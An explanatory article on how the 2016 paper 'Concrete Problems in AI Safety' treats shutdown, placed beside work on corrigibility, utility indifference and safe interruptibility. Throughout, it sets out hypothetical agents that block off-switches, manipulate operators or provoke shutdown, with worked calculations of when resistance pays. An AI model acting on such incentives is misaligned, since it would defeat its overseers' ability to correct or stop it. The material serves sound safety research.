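# Shutdown and Human Correction in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016)

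## What was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and what was the shutdown problem in 2016?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a research paper about accidents in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data or from trial and error instead of following rules written by people. The paper lists six authors: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups; John Schulman of OpenAI; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford University; and Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley. The first version appeared on 21 June 2016 and a revised one on 25 July. The paper sets out five research problems, reviews earlier work on them and proposes experiments. Switching a system off is not one of the five problems and comes up only once, in an aside in the section on side effects.

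"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addressed machine learning researchers and described its whole subject in terms of two standard methods: supervised classification, in which a program learns to label examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries out actions and learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Its authors also wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately.

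### Accidents and the five problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a machine learning system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the deployed system failed at it in a way that caused harm. The definition excludes deliberate harm. The paper classes fooling a face recognition system as a security problem and training a program to break into websites as abuse, and covers each in a line in a closing list of related subjects.

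Amodei and colleagues sort accidents into three kinds by where the design went wrong. In the first, the designer specifies the wrong objective function, the formal score that the system maximises (in reinforcement learning, the reward), so even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. In the second, the designer has the right objective, or at least a way of checking it, such as asking a person, but checking often is impractical, and the system extrapolates badly from the few checks it gets. In the third, the objective is right and the system would behave well if its beliefs were correct, but it learned from too little or badly chosen data, or used a model too simple for the job.

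A fictional robot that cleans an office illustrates all five problems.

| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Wrong objective | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Wrong objective | Disable its own vision, if it earns reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Objective too expensive to check often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can seldom ask whose things are whose |
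| Safe exploration | Imperfect learning | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Imperfect learning | Bring habits from factory floors into an office, where they are dangerous |

"Distributional shift" means a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those it meets in use. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that the rows overlap somewhat. For example, when an objective is hard to evaluate, a substitute that is easy to evaluate may leave out side effects that a thorough check would have caught, so a failure of oversight can result in a side effect such as a broken vase.

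### The shutdown problem

Suppose a robot carries one box per step for ten steps and earns 1 point for each box. After step 3, someone reaches for the off-switch. The robot finishes with 3 points if it lets them press the switch, or 10 if it blocks them and carries all ten boxes. A robot that only maximises points will block the switch.

This robot can have a reason to avoid shutdown without wanting to survive, feeling fear or having any idea of itself. Being off affects its score only because an inactive robot carries no boxes. Russell (2017), a Berkeley computer scientist, summarized the point as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" on a slide in a workshop talk.

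The conclusion still holds if the robot is unsure what people will do and if blocking the switch uses up time. Suppose the robot assigns probability *p* to someone switching it off after step 3, and blocking the switch in advance takes one step, which leaves time for nine boxes. Leaving the switch alone earns 10 points with probability 1 − *p* and 3 points with probability *p*, an average of 10 − 7*p*. Blocking it earns 9, so blocking is better once *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. The threshold is lower for longer tasks. With a hundred boxes and the same threat after step 3, leaving the switch alone earns an average of 100 − 97*p* and blocking it earns 99, so a chance of just over 1% is enough to make blocking better.

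In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues stated the shutdown problem mathematically. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They looked for an objective function that would satisfy five conditions at once. The agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button. It must have no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it must pursue its ordinary goal.

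The condition against bringing the press about may look odd. It is there because of an obvious repair, which is to pay the agent for shutting down. In the model that Soares and colleagues used, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. An agent that stays on collects its ordinary score. An agent that shuts down after a press collects a fixed payoff *c*. Now give the agent some manipulative first move that lowers its ordinary score by an amount χ, from *v* + χ to *v*, and raises the chance that nobody presses the button by δ. If *q* is the chance that nobody would have pressed anyway, the manipulation pays whenever

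δ(*v* − *c*) > *q*χ.

The left side is what the agent gains by staying on more often, and the right side is what it loses through the manipulation. For the box robot, *v* is 9, *c* is 3, χ is 1, δ is *p* and *q* is 1 − *p*, so the formula gives the same threshold of 1/7.

A higher *c* removes the reason to block shutdown, but if *c* is too high, the robot has a reason to cause its own shutdown. For example, a robot that gets 12 points for shutting down on command and at most 10 for working does best by getting somebody to press the button. Soares and colleagues thought this could be very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing it.

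A payoff between the two exactly matches what the agent could have earned by staying on. For the box robot that is 10 points, as if it had carried the seven missing boxes. The robot then carries one box fewer if it blocks the switch, and gains nothing by provoking a press. This idea is called utility indifference. Its weakness is that an indifferent agent also has no reason to look after its switch. If the wiring comes loose, mending it takes a step that the robot could have spent on a box. Hadfield-Menell made this objection in *The Off Switch*, slides from a 2016 talk. Soares and colleagues had not claimed otherwise, and wrote that they knew of no solution that met all five conditions.

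They also considered the fix most people probably think of first, which is to subtract points for touching the switch, deceiving the programmers and so on. They found it generally unsatisfactory. The agent still gains by staying on, so a penalty gives it a reason to look for a way to stay on that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compared this to a toaster that burns the bread, which a sensible engineer would not fix by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

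Very little of this applied to the machines of 2016, as Soares and colleagues acknowledged. Programming a simple agent to stop at the press of a button is easy. The difficulty begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, guarding the button, talking its operators out of pressing it, or building a second agent that has no button. The box robot example shows what a reward maximiser would have reason to do if it understood its situation, but few systems at the time had any such understanding.

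### Corrigibility and safe interruptibility

Corrigibility is a broader notion than shutdown. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, including shutdown buttons, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. On this view, shutdown is only the crudest kind of correction. Their paper studies it because it is simple enough to express in equations, but they did not expect anyone to fit real agents with literal buttons based on those equations. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) made the text public on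 18 October 2014, three months before the workshop where it was presented.

Safe interruptibility is a narrower idea about learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry a box in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. The average trip is then worth 0.5, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors. The interruptions were meant to protect the robot, but it treats them as part of the task and learns an unintended bias toward staying indoors. In a safely interruptible agent, this bias fades. However often people have interrupted the agent, it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

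Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. While the interruption lasts, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as "stop moving". Safe interruptibility depends on whether the learning rule lets these forced actions distort its estimates. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it actually does, so forced stops have no lasting effect on its estimates. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so forced stops lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so after a small change, which makes it update on the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

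These proofs describe only what happens in the long run, and they require that interruptions sometimes fail at first, since an agent that people stop every time may never explore enough to learn the task. They also assume a correct reward function, but much of the worry about shutdown concerns cases where the designer got it wrong. Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run such an agent. They offered this as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. They left open whether every learning algorithm could have the property, and named methods that search directly for a good policy as a doubtful case.

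MIRI (2016) explained in a post on 1 June that interruptibility formalises one part of corrigibility, an agent's indifference to people intervening in its everyday actions. Utility indifference was an earlier attempt at another part, indifference to people changing the agent's goals.

### Shutdown in the news, June 2016

When *Concrete Problems* came out, corrigibility and safe interruptibility each had a paper, and a third piece of work was circulating. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* lists a talk on 8 June by Dylan Hadfield-Menell of UC Berkeley about designing an off-switch. His slides quote the 2015 definition of corrigibility, use "The Shutdown Problem" as a heading, and propose a robot that is uncertain about its own reward. Amodei and colleagues knew of this research. Their reference list includes the interruptibility paper and an off-switch manuscript by Hadfield-Menell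 and others, and their acknowledgements thank both Orseau and Hadfield-Menell.

The general public had also heard about shutdown research, because the press covered Orseau's paper with Armstrong in early June. Orseau worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014 and that was separate from Google Brain. On 4 June, Android Authority's *Google making it possible to securely stop AI robots from causing harm* (2016) called the system "a kill switch of sorts". In a similar World Economic Forum piece that month, *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, Myers (2016) presented the red button as an answer to machines that "go rogue". Newsweek went further and suggested that the methods could one day save humanity from an AI apocalypse. The paper's theorem, which is about bias in Q-learning and Sarsa, is too narrow to support that claim.

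The subject seems to have been less familiar to machine learning researchers, the readers Amodei and colleagues were writing for. In a statement of 8 June, Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), Armstrong said there was "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community", which he attributed to the newness of the field. *Concrete Problems* appeared thirteen days later.

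## Did the paper leave shutdown out, or place it under side effects?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions shutdown in one sentence of its section on side effects, and calls it "an interesting problem in its own right" there. The placement suggests that Amodei and colleagues saw resistance to being switched off as another side effect, like the broken vase in the paper's example, while the wording suggests they saw it as a separate problem. The wording is the better guide, but they wrote too little about shutdown for anyone to be sure what all six of them thought.

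### The sentence and its surroundings

The section on side effects describes five ways to stop an agent from damaging things that its objective function leaves out. Designers could write an impact penalty by hand. A system could learn one from experience with many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Designers could also penalise an agent's influence, meaning its power to cause effects, whether or not it uses that power. This would discourage a cleaning robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. They could make the agent uncertain about its own reward and have it assume that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. Shutdown comes up under the remaining approach, "Multi-Agent Approaches".

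This approach starts from the observation that an agent has no need to avoid a side effect everybody likes. Amodei and colleagues therefore treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for harms that fall on others. Their real goal is an agent that understands the other agents around it, including people, and does not harm their interests.

The paper raises shutdown while discussing cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a way to avoid side effects. In this method, which Hadfield-Menell and others had just proposed, a person and an agent work together towards the person's goals, and the agent has to infer what those goals are. The paper says the same concept can apply where people want to be sure that an agent will not block a human from shutting it down when it misbehaves, and it cites the off-switch manuscript by Hadfield-Menell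 and others. It adds in parentheses that the "shutdown" issue is interesting in its own right and that Orseau and Armstrong also study it. It then says that practical systems are still a long way from modelling people richly enough to avoid unwanted side effects in general.

The sentence appears in the first version and the July revision, so it was not added later in response to readers who had noticed a gap.

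"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" probably puts "shutdown" in quotation marks because it is borrowing an existing label. Yudkowsky's *Shutdown problem* (2016) had appeared on 28 March on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment.

In the passage, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" connects shutdown to side effects through cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It presents the method as a way to avoid side effects, then points out that it also applies to shutdown. That does not make shutdown a kind of side effect, because one method can address two different problems.

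The rest of the section is not about switches. Amodei and colleagues propose experiments in which an agent moves a block through a room full of vases, arranged differently each time, to see whether it learns to avoid obstacles that nobody told it about. They suggest that existing test environments with lava flows, rooms and keys might also work. None of these includes a person who might want to stop the agent.

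"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also doesn't mention shutdown when it warns that the crudest impact penalty, which counts any difference from the starting state against an agent, would make the agent resist changes that other agents cause. A person reaching for an off-switch would have been an obvious example. If the authors had seen shutdown as a side-effects problem, this would have been a natural place to say so. But an argument from silence is never very strong, and a paper that covers five problems in a couple of dozen pages had to leave out plenty of natural examples.

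Outside its section on side effects, the paper comes closest to shutdown when it proposes planting "trip wires" to reveal reward hacking and stopping any agent that triggers one. It notes that a capable agent might spot the trip wire, but does not discuss whether the agent might resist being stopped.

### What the authors cited and whom they thanked

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says little about shutdown, but its references suggest that its authors knew there was much to say. Besides the off-switch manuscript and the interruptibility paper, it cites two older pieces by Stuart Armstrong, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One is a 2010 technical report on utility indifference, the idea of compensating an agent for exactly what it would lose through an intervention. The other is an informal 2012 piece on agents with a low impact on the world.

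| Work | Subject | Where the 2016 paper cites it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Off-Switch*, Hadfield-Menell and others (2016) | When an agent has reason to let people switch it off | The shutdown sentence, and again under reward hacking |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) | Keeping interruptions from distorting what an agent learns | The shutdown sentence |
| *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) | Intervening in an agent's goals without giving it a reason to resist | The closing survey of related efforts |
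| *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) | Limiting how much an agent changes the world | The start of the section on side effects |
| *Corrigibility*, Soares and others (2015) | Getting an agent to tolerate correction | Nowhere |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not cite *Corrigibility*, the work that states the shutdown problem most fully, or use the word "corrigibility". The omission is odd because the reference list includes other works by all four *Corrigibility* authors: Soares and Fallenstein on decision theory, Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk, and several by Armstrong. The July revision expanded the list from 165 entries to 170 but still did not include *Corrigibility*.

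Amodei and colleagues cite five works by researchers at MIRI, the institute where Soares and Fallenstein worked, on online learning, probabilities for logical statements, cooperation between programs, decision theory, and agents that optimise only to a limited degree. In the first version, they describe MIRI's research as focused on high-level issues in fields such as philosophy and decision theory. In the revision, they are more specific about what MIRI's research and their own paper have in common, naming wireheading (an agent tampering with its own reward), environmental embedding (the machinery computing the reward is itself part of the world the agent acts on) and counterfactual reasoning. Shutdown would have fitted on this list, since MIRI had published a paper on it and the authors had just called it interesting. They did not include it when they revised the passage, though the examples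 need not be a complete list.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites the report on utility indifference without mentioning its connection to shutdown. It groups the report with other Future of Humanity Institute work on how AI systems might learn or carry out humanity's preferences. The report's central idea is one of the main proposals for the off-switch. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Utility indifference*, explains how designers could build it in. They combine two utility functions, which are scores for outcomes. One is an ordinary function for worlds where nobody presses the switch, and the other favours suspension in worlds where somebody does. Adding a constant to a utility function does not change which actions it favours, so the designers can add whatever constant makes the two expected scores equal.

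"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the off-switch manuscript a second time in its discussion of wireheading, which belongs to reward hacking. The paper says there that wireheading is especially worrying when a human takes part in giving the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The paper therefore does not treat the manuscript as relevant only to side effects.

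The acknowledgements also suggest that Amodei and colleagues knew of the work on shutdown. They thank Orseau among nine people who gave "detailed feedback and suggestions" on the paper, and they thank Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Taylor of MIRI for discussions and comments. The acknowledgements do not show what anyone discussed, and perhaps Orseau's comments concerned his earlier work on agents that deceive their own senses, which the paper also cites. But Amodei and colleagues had two 2016 manuscripts on shutdown and a 2010 report on utility indifference, and they were in touch with people who worked on the subject. They very probably knew that shutdown was an open problem and chose to give it one sentence. Olah (2016) stressed grounding concerns in real machine learning research when he announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and that emphasis may have something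 to do with the choice.

### Did the authors mean side effects to cover shutdown?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can fairly be read as placing shutdown under side effects, because its explanation of what causes them also fits an off-switch. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective function covering one aspect of the environment implies indifference to everything else, so an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. The box-carrying robot's objective counts only boxes. If disabling its off-switch means more boxes, the robot will disable it, much as it would knock over a vase in its path.

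The paper's account of externalities also suggests that shutdown belongs under side effects. People have an interest in being able to stop a machine that is doing something they dislike. An agent that blocks them harms this interest, and an agent that took care not to harm others' interests would not interfere with its off switch. If avoiding side effects is a stand-in for this kind of care, then part of its purpose is to let people reach the switch.

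Amodei came closest to saying something like this two months later, in a conversation with Seth Baum, who heads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*. When Baum asked how people had received the paper, Amodei replied that people worried about the long-term risks of AI had liked it despite its focus on nearer problems. He said many of the risks that concern them "can be seen as instances" of the problems in the paper, "in particular the negative side effects and reward hacking". He thought the same problems in a system more powerful than people would lead to some of the scenarios that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes. Amodei called his difference with the people worried about long-term risks "tactical". He wanted problems on which he could run a test, look at the result and try again.

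Amodei's remark only partly supports the conclusion that an AI's refusal to be switched off is an instance of one of the five problems. He spoke of "a lot of" the longer-term risks, which leaves room for exceptions. Neither man mentions shutdown in the conversation that Conn published, and Amodei's examples of side effects were the vase and parents who have to avoid running anyone over as they drive their children to school. Bostrom does discuss AI systems that protect themselves from interference, so Amodei may well have had resistance to shutdown in mind, but that is a guess.

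Even if the guess is right, Amodei named two problems, and resistance to shutdown fits reward hacking about as well as it fits side effects. Suppose an agent finds a way to give itself the maximum reward forever. Switching it off or repairing the fault would end that reward, so the agent has a reason to stop anyone from doing either. Amodei and colleagues came close to this idea in 2016 when they wrote that an agent which has found an easy hack "won't be inclined to stop". Amodei's remark is therefore only weak evidence that he would have put shutdown under side effects, though it is good evidence that he thought the five problems covered most of what worried people about advanced AI.

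The case against placing shutdown under side effects begins with the phrase "in its own right". People don't usually describe one example of a problem this way. A writer who used a broken vase to illustrate side effects wouldn't add that vase-breaking is an interesting problem in its own right and cite a separate paper on it. The phrase implies that shutdown is of interest beyond the paper's use of it. The work cited, by Orseau and Armstrong, also has little to do with side effects. Their robot learns from its interruptions to stay indoors, and it doesn't damage anything.

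"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also never claims that an agent that avoided side effects would let people switch it off. The stated hope is to prevent "or at least bound the incidental harm" that an agent might do. "Incidental" describes breaking a vase better than it describes disabling an off switch. A robot breaks the vase because the vase is in the way, and if someone moves the vase to another room, the robot has no reason to go after it. A switch that stops the robot threatens its task wherever the switch is, as long as somebody might press it. Moving the switch out of the robot's path could even give the robot a reason to look for it. The paper doesn't draw this distinction, so the distinction shows only that the paper's wording fits shutdown poorly, and the authors may not have been thinking about shutdown.

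"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concedes that practical systems were a long way off. Strictly, this applies only to systems that can avoid side effects in general by modelling other agents. But the paper links side effects to shutdown only through this method, so it could hardly suggest that work on side effects would soon solve the shutdown problem.

Armstrong's work also suggests that the authors probably saw shutdown and side effects as separate problems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credits his 2012 piece with an informal version of the side-effects problem, under the heading "low impact agents". By then he had written his report on utility indifference, and in 2016 he published the work on interruptibility with Orseau. In his own research, limiting an agent's impact and making an agent accept intervention were separate projects. "Concrete Problems" cites the three works in separate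 places, apart from the one sentence where interruptibility appears in a parenthesis.

The sentence about shutdown most likely appears under side effects because that is the only place where "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The off-switch manuscript came from the same research group in the same year as that method and applies the group's way of thinking to a particular case, so it was natural to mention the manuscript after describing the method. Any aside about using the method for shutdown would have ended up under side effects, whatever kind of problem the authors thought shutdown was.

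The text clearly favors the view that shutdown was a separate problem. The authors' explicit words support this view, while the view that they placed shutdown under side effects relies on the position of a sentence and on an interview that never mentions shutdown. There is much less evidence of what they believed. The six authors may have disagreed or never discussed the question, and only Amodei's remarks two months later come close to addressing it. They may also have held an intermediate view, in which an agent that understood and respected people's interests would cause fewer side effects and be less likely to resist shutdown, but much of the shutdown problem would remain. This is roughly what the sentence implies if read literally.

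### A main safeguard or a backup?

Other researchers did link shutdown to low impact, but as a problem that a measure of low impact might help solve. Arbital files its article *Shutdown utility function* under "Low impact". The article is about the goal an agent should adopt once someone has pressed its shutdown button. Arbital rejects giving all outcomes equal utility, because this leaves the agent's behaviour undefined, and its internal machinery might carry on and do something coherent and harmful. The designers need a goal that picks out harmless behaviour, and a good measure of low impact could supply one.

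Low impact helps describe what a safe stop looks like. It does not by itself explain why the agent would leave the shutdown button alone beforehand, which is the problem utility indifference addresses. Solving the side-effects problem would therefore provide only part of a solution to shutdown.

Even treating low impact and side effects as the same problem is open to some doubt. *Low impact versus low side effects*, a forum post written after a talk with Victoria Krakovna, whom *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also thanks for detailed feedback, describes the two as related but different in critical ways. Both choose a baseline world and penalise the agent for the distance between that world and the actual one. That distance could be a weighted sum over a huge number of variables, such as stock prices, air pressure and the odds of films winning Oscars. *Concrete Problems* did not distinguish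 the two when it cited Armstrong's low-impact agents as an earlier version of its own problem.

The relation between side effects and off-switches came up directly in 2018. On 16 June, Alex Turner, who had set out to make progress on one of the paper's five problems, proposed a method called whitelisting in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). Designers list the kinds of change that an agent may cause to objects, and the agent loses reward for any other kind. If the list doesn't allow a vase to become a broken vase, the agent loses reward for breaking one, even if nobody gave it a rule about vases.

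In the comments under *Worrying about the Vase*, one reader doubted that avoiding side effects would matter in the long run. The reader argued that people will give AI systems tasks such as "make money" or "win this war", which cannot be done without many side effects. To do them acceptably, a system needs a detailed model of what its user values. For instance, the model must permit taking advantage of a quirk in the stock market but rule out hacking a bank. A system with such a model could also handle simpler tasks safely, without a separate method for avoiding side effects.

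A reply pointed out that this assumes the system's values are already right. Its designers may not be sure of them, so they "might want to install off-buttons and impact measures for extra safety". The reply added that large side effects tend to come with pushing a goal to extremes, so a cautious penalty on impact would limit the damage if the goal turned out to be wrong.

The reader took this to mean that minimising impact was "a second line of defense or a backup safety mechanism", whereas the reader thought the 2016 paper had introduced avoiding side effects as a primary one. That reading of the paper is reasonable but slightly generous. Amodei and colleagues write that designers should really have formalised something like "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible", which makes the avoidance part of the objective itself. But at the end of the section, they say that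 good approaches would not replace extensive testing or designers thinking through how each system might fail.

An off-switch is a separate safeguard whether avoiding side effects is the primary safeguard or a backup. In the first case, the switch is for when avoiding side effects fails. In the second, both are backups, as in the reply about "off-buttons and impact measures". Both then limit the harm from a badly specified objective, which may be why they are often mentioned together. But an agent could have one without the other, and the person who wrote the reply evidently wanted both.

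Turner himself came closer to treating interference with people as a side effect. Elsewhere in the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*, he admitted that whitelisting overlooked, in environments with other agents, "that restricting autonomy is also a side effect". Blocking somebody from using an off-switch surely restricts their autonomy, so the idea of a side effect could be extended to include resistance to shutdown. Turner's point is close to what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had said about other people's interests. But he was describing a gap in his method, and he had no fix for it at the time.

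Another commenter tried to handle tasks like "make money" by separating the effects that follow from achieving the goal from all other effects. If a robot builds a house, somebody being able to live in it follows from the finished house and is probably welcome, while effects that don't follow from the finished house are more likely to be unintended. The commenter admitted that this distinction doesn't perfectly match the one between intended and unintended effects, and that the approach depends on translating the system's model of the world into terms people understand, which was an unsolved problem. The approach is also harder to apply when people are involved. One effect of a robot building a house is that somebody sees it doing so, and the commenter was unsure how to describe such effects formally. An operator seeing what the robot is doing and deciding to stop it would be an effect of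 this kind.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner described two hopes for the idea. The practical one was to get a robot to do its task in a breakable environment without breaking things. The more ambitious one was that people who could not write down a perfect objective for a very capable AI might still get useful work out of it while it changed the world only a little. This second hope had been part of his motivation when he began, but he said he was no longer as excited about its prospects.

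## What reasons did the authors give for their five problems, and do they explain the absence of shutdown?

Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could start testing in 2016 and that mattered for the most advanced machine learning systems of the time. They did not explain why shutdown got no heading of its own, either in the paper, in Olah's announcement, or in Amodei's interview two months later. The most likely reason, which can only be inferred, is that they sorted their problems by what goes wrong in the design of a system, and several kinds of design failure could lead an agent to resist shutdown.

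### The stated reasons

Amodei and colleagues preferred to describe the risk of AI accidents through practical problems with modern methods. Public discussion before 2016 had mostly focused on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to needless, imprecise speculation. They noted that critics had already made this complaint, and cited a 2015 article by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, on ethical guidelines for a superintelligence.

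"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers problems that were not yet causing trouble. It names three trends that its authors expected to make accidents matter more: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. Their point about autonomy comes close to the subject of shutdown. A speech system that just makes recommendations can usually do only limited harm, they wrote, but a system that controls an industrial process can do harm that "humans cannot necessarily correct or oversee". The difficulty of correcting machines was thus one of their reasons for studying accidents, though they did not make it one of the five problems.

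In their conclusion, the authors described small accidents as a very concrete threat, both because of the harm itself and because people might justifiably lose trust in automated systems. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge, but wanted an approach to safety that would still apply as systems became more powerful. They expected experiments on current systems to help address both short-term and long-term risks.

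Olah made much the same case on Google's research blog on 22 June. He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". He also called the five problems long-term research questions and "minor issues today", which weakens the suggestion that shutdown was too remote a problem to include.

Amodei gave a fuller account in the interview that Conn published. While working on speech recognition, he had noticed that a system trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet surroundings did terribly with accents or background noise. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, which Google had recently said it was using to control power in its data centres. He thought that once a system controls physical things directly, more can go wrong, often in quite mundane ways.

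Amodei found a fair amount of research on such failures, but it was scattered. Work on one kind of failure often had little connection to work on another, many papers dealt with a single application, and much of the research was older than the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning and warned about machines smarter than people. He found their writing thought-provoking, but believed researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems people were already building. He saw "a middle space" between the two bodies of work, and the paper was meant to fill it by reviewing the existing research and setting an agenda.

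Amodei also thought that concrete problems would persuade sceptics. He mentioned Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had spoken out against long-term worries about AI but had praised the paper's authors in the press. Amodei thought that people like Etzioni had many of their doubts because the worries were vague and nobody had told them how to work on the problem. He said the paper posed problems that a researcher could sit down and write a paper on.

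Amodei had called his difference with people who worried about long-term risks "tactical". It went back at least to October 2013, when he and Steinhardt questioned Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI at a meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could take a powerful system built without concern for safety and make it safe afterwards. Steinhardt thought it was more a matter of degree, and that the more technical safety research people did, the later in a system's development they could use it. Amodei asked whether a vision system that worked like a neural network would already be unsafe as a component. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to use one, and that he mainly worried about parts that could change the system's own policies.

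The two sides disagreed more about method than about what might go wrong. Yudkowsky warned that a policy might work 10,000 times in simulation and then fail in the real world, because real-world conditions don't come from the same distribution as the simulations. The 2016 paper calls a similar problem distributional shift. Amodei and Steinhardt had heard MIRI's concerns first-hand more than two years before they helped write the paper, so ignorance of that work is a poor explanation for anything they left out.

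They also had ties to a funder interested in the subject. On 22 June 2016, Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of his organisation. He did not name the four, but Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had named Amodei and Steinhardt as advisors and treated losing control of advanced agents as a serious possibility. Karnofsky recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know how tractable the risks of advanced AI were, and as a guide to the research he would be most excited to fund. These ties show that at least some of the authors had contact with people who took loss of control seriously, but not that the funder had any say in the choice of problems.

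### The essays that inspired the paper

Amodei and colleagues say that parts of the paper were inspired by informal work by two co-authors, a 2015 essay by Steinhardt and a collection of online essays by Christiano called "AI Control".

In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt, then a PhD student, argued that AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge, and probably extra precautions as well. One of his reasons for ordinary engineering care was that learned models are fragile. A program that picked out names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset but 58% accurate on another that looked similar.

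Steinhardt based his case for extra precautions partly on a difference between knowledge and values. If an AI learns a false fact, its failed predictions may expose the error, but it might never receive evidence that it has learned the wrong values. An operator who switches the AI off would be giving it some evidence of this, though Steinhardt did not make this connection.

He proposed five research directions, and shutdown is not among them. The 2016 paper covers all five in some form, but its headings do not name most of them.

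| Steinhardt's research direction (2015) | Nearest counterpart in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|
| Learning values instead of coding them by hand | Methods for inferring rewards, under side effects and reward hacking |
| Learning from weak or unreliable supervision | Scalable oversight |
| Formal specification and verification | One suggestion among several for preventing reward hacking |
| Making an AI's reasoning transparent | A line in the closing list of related problems |
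| Assessing risks and planning for them | Partly a line on policy in the same list |

Transparency is the strongest example, because it got a single line even though two of the six authors cared about it. Steinhardt thought that, to the extent people could see how an AI made decisions, they could fairly easily ensure that its effects were good. Olah was known for his work on visualising neural networks. The lack of a heading for shutdown is therefore weak evidence of how important the authors thought it was.

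Steinhardt also knew the argument that leads to the shutdown problem. He cited Steve Omohundro's claim that advanced agents with almost any values would share certain drives, and he thanked Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, for comments on a draft. He warned that people might lose the ability to "meaningfully understand or intervene in" complex systems. But he was discussing opaque systems, such as those involved in the 2010 stock market Flash Crash, and he suggested making systems easier to understand.

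Christiano's contribution is clearest in the discussion of scalable oversight, which the authors say draws heavily on one of his essays. Another of his essays, *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, bears more directly on shutdown. Christiano imagines an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate the actions in practice, so he can oversee many such agents at once.

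Christiano lists several advantages of an approval-directed agent over a goal-directed one. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake and would have a reason to hide it. An approval-directed agent can correct flaws in its own design, and will look for them if its overseer wants it to. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes lackadaisical, and people soon notice.

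The list of advantages does not mention shutdown, but the method seems to apply. Suppose that the box-carrying robot is approval-directed and Hugh reaches for its switch after the third box. The robot predicts how Hugh would rate blocking his hand. He would presumably rate it badly, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The seven boxes it could still have carried affect the decision only through Hugh's opinion of them. Shutdown therefore needs no special treatment as long as the agent predicts approval correctly and has no other goals.

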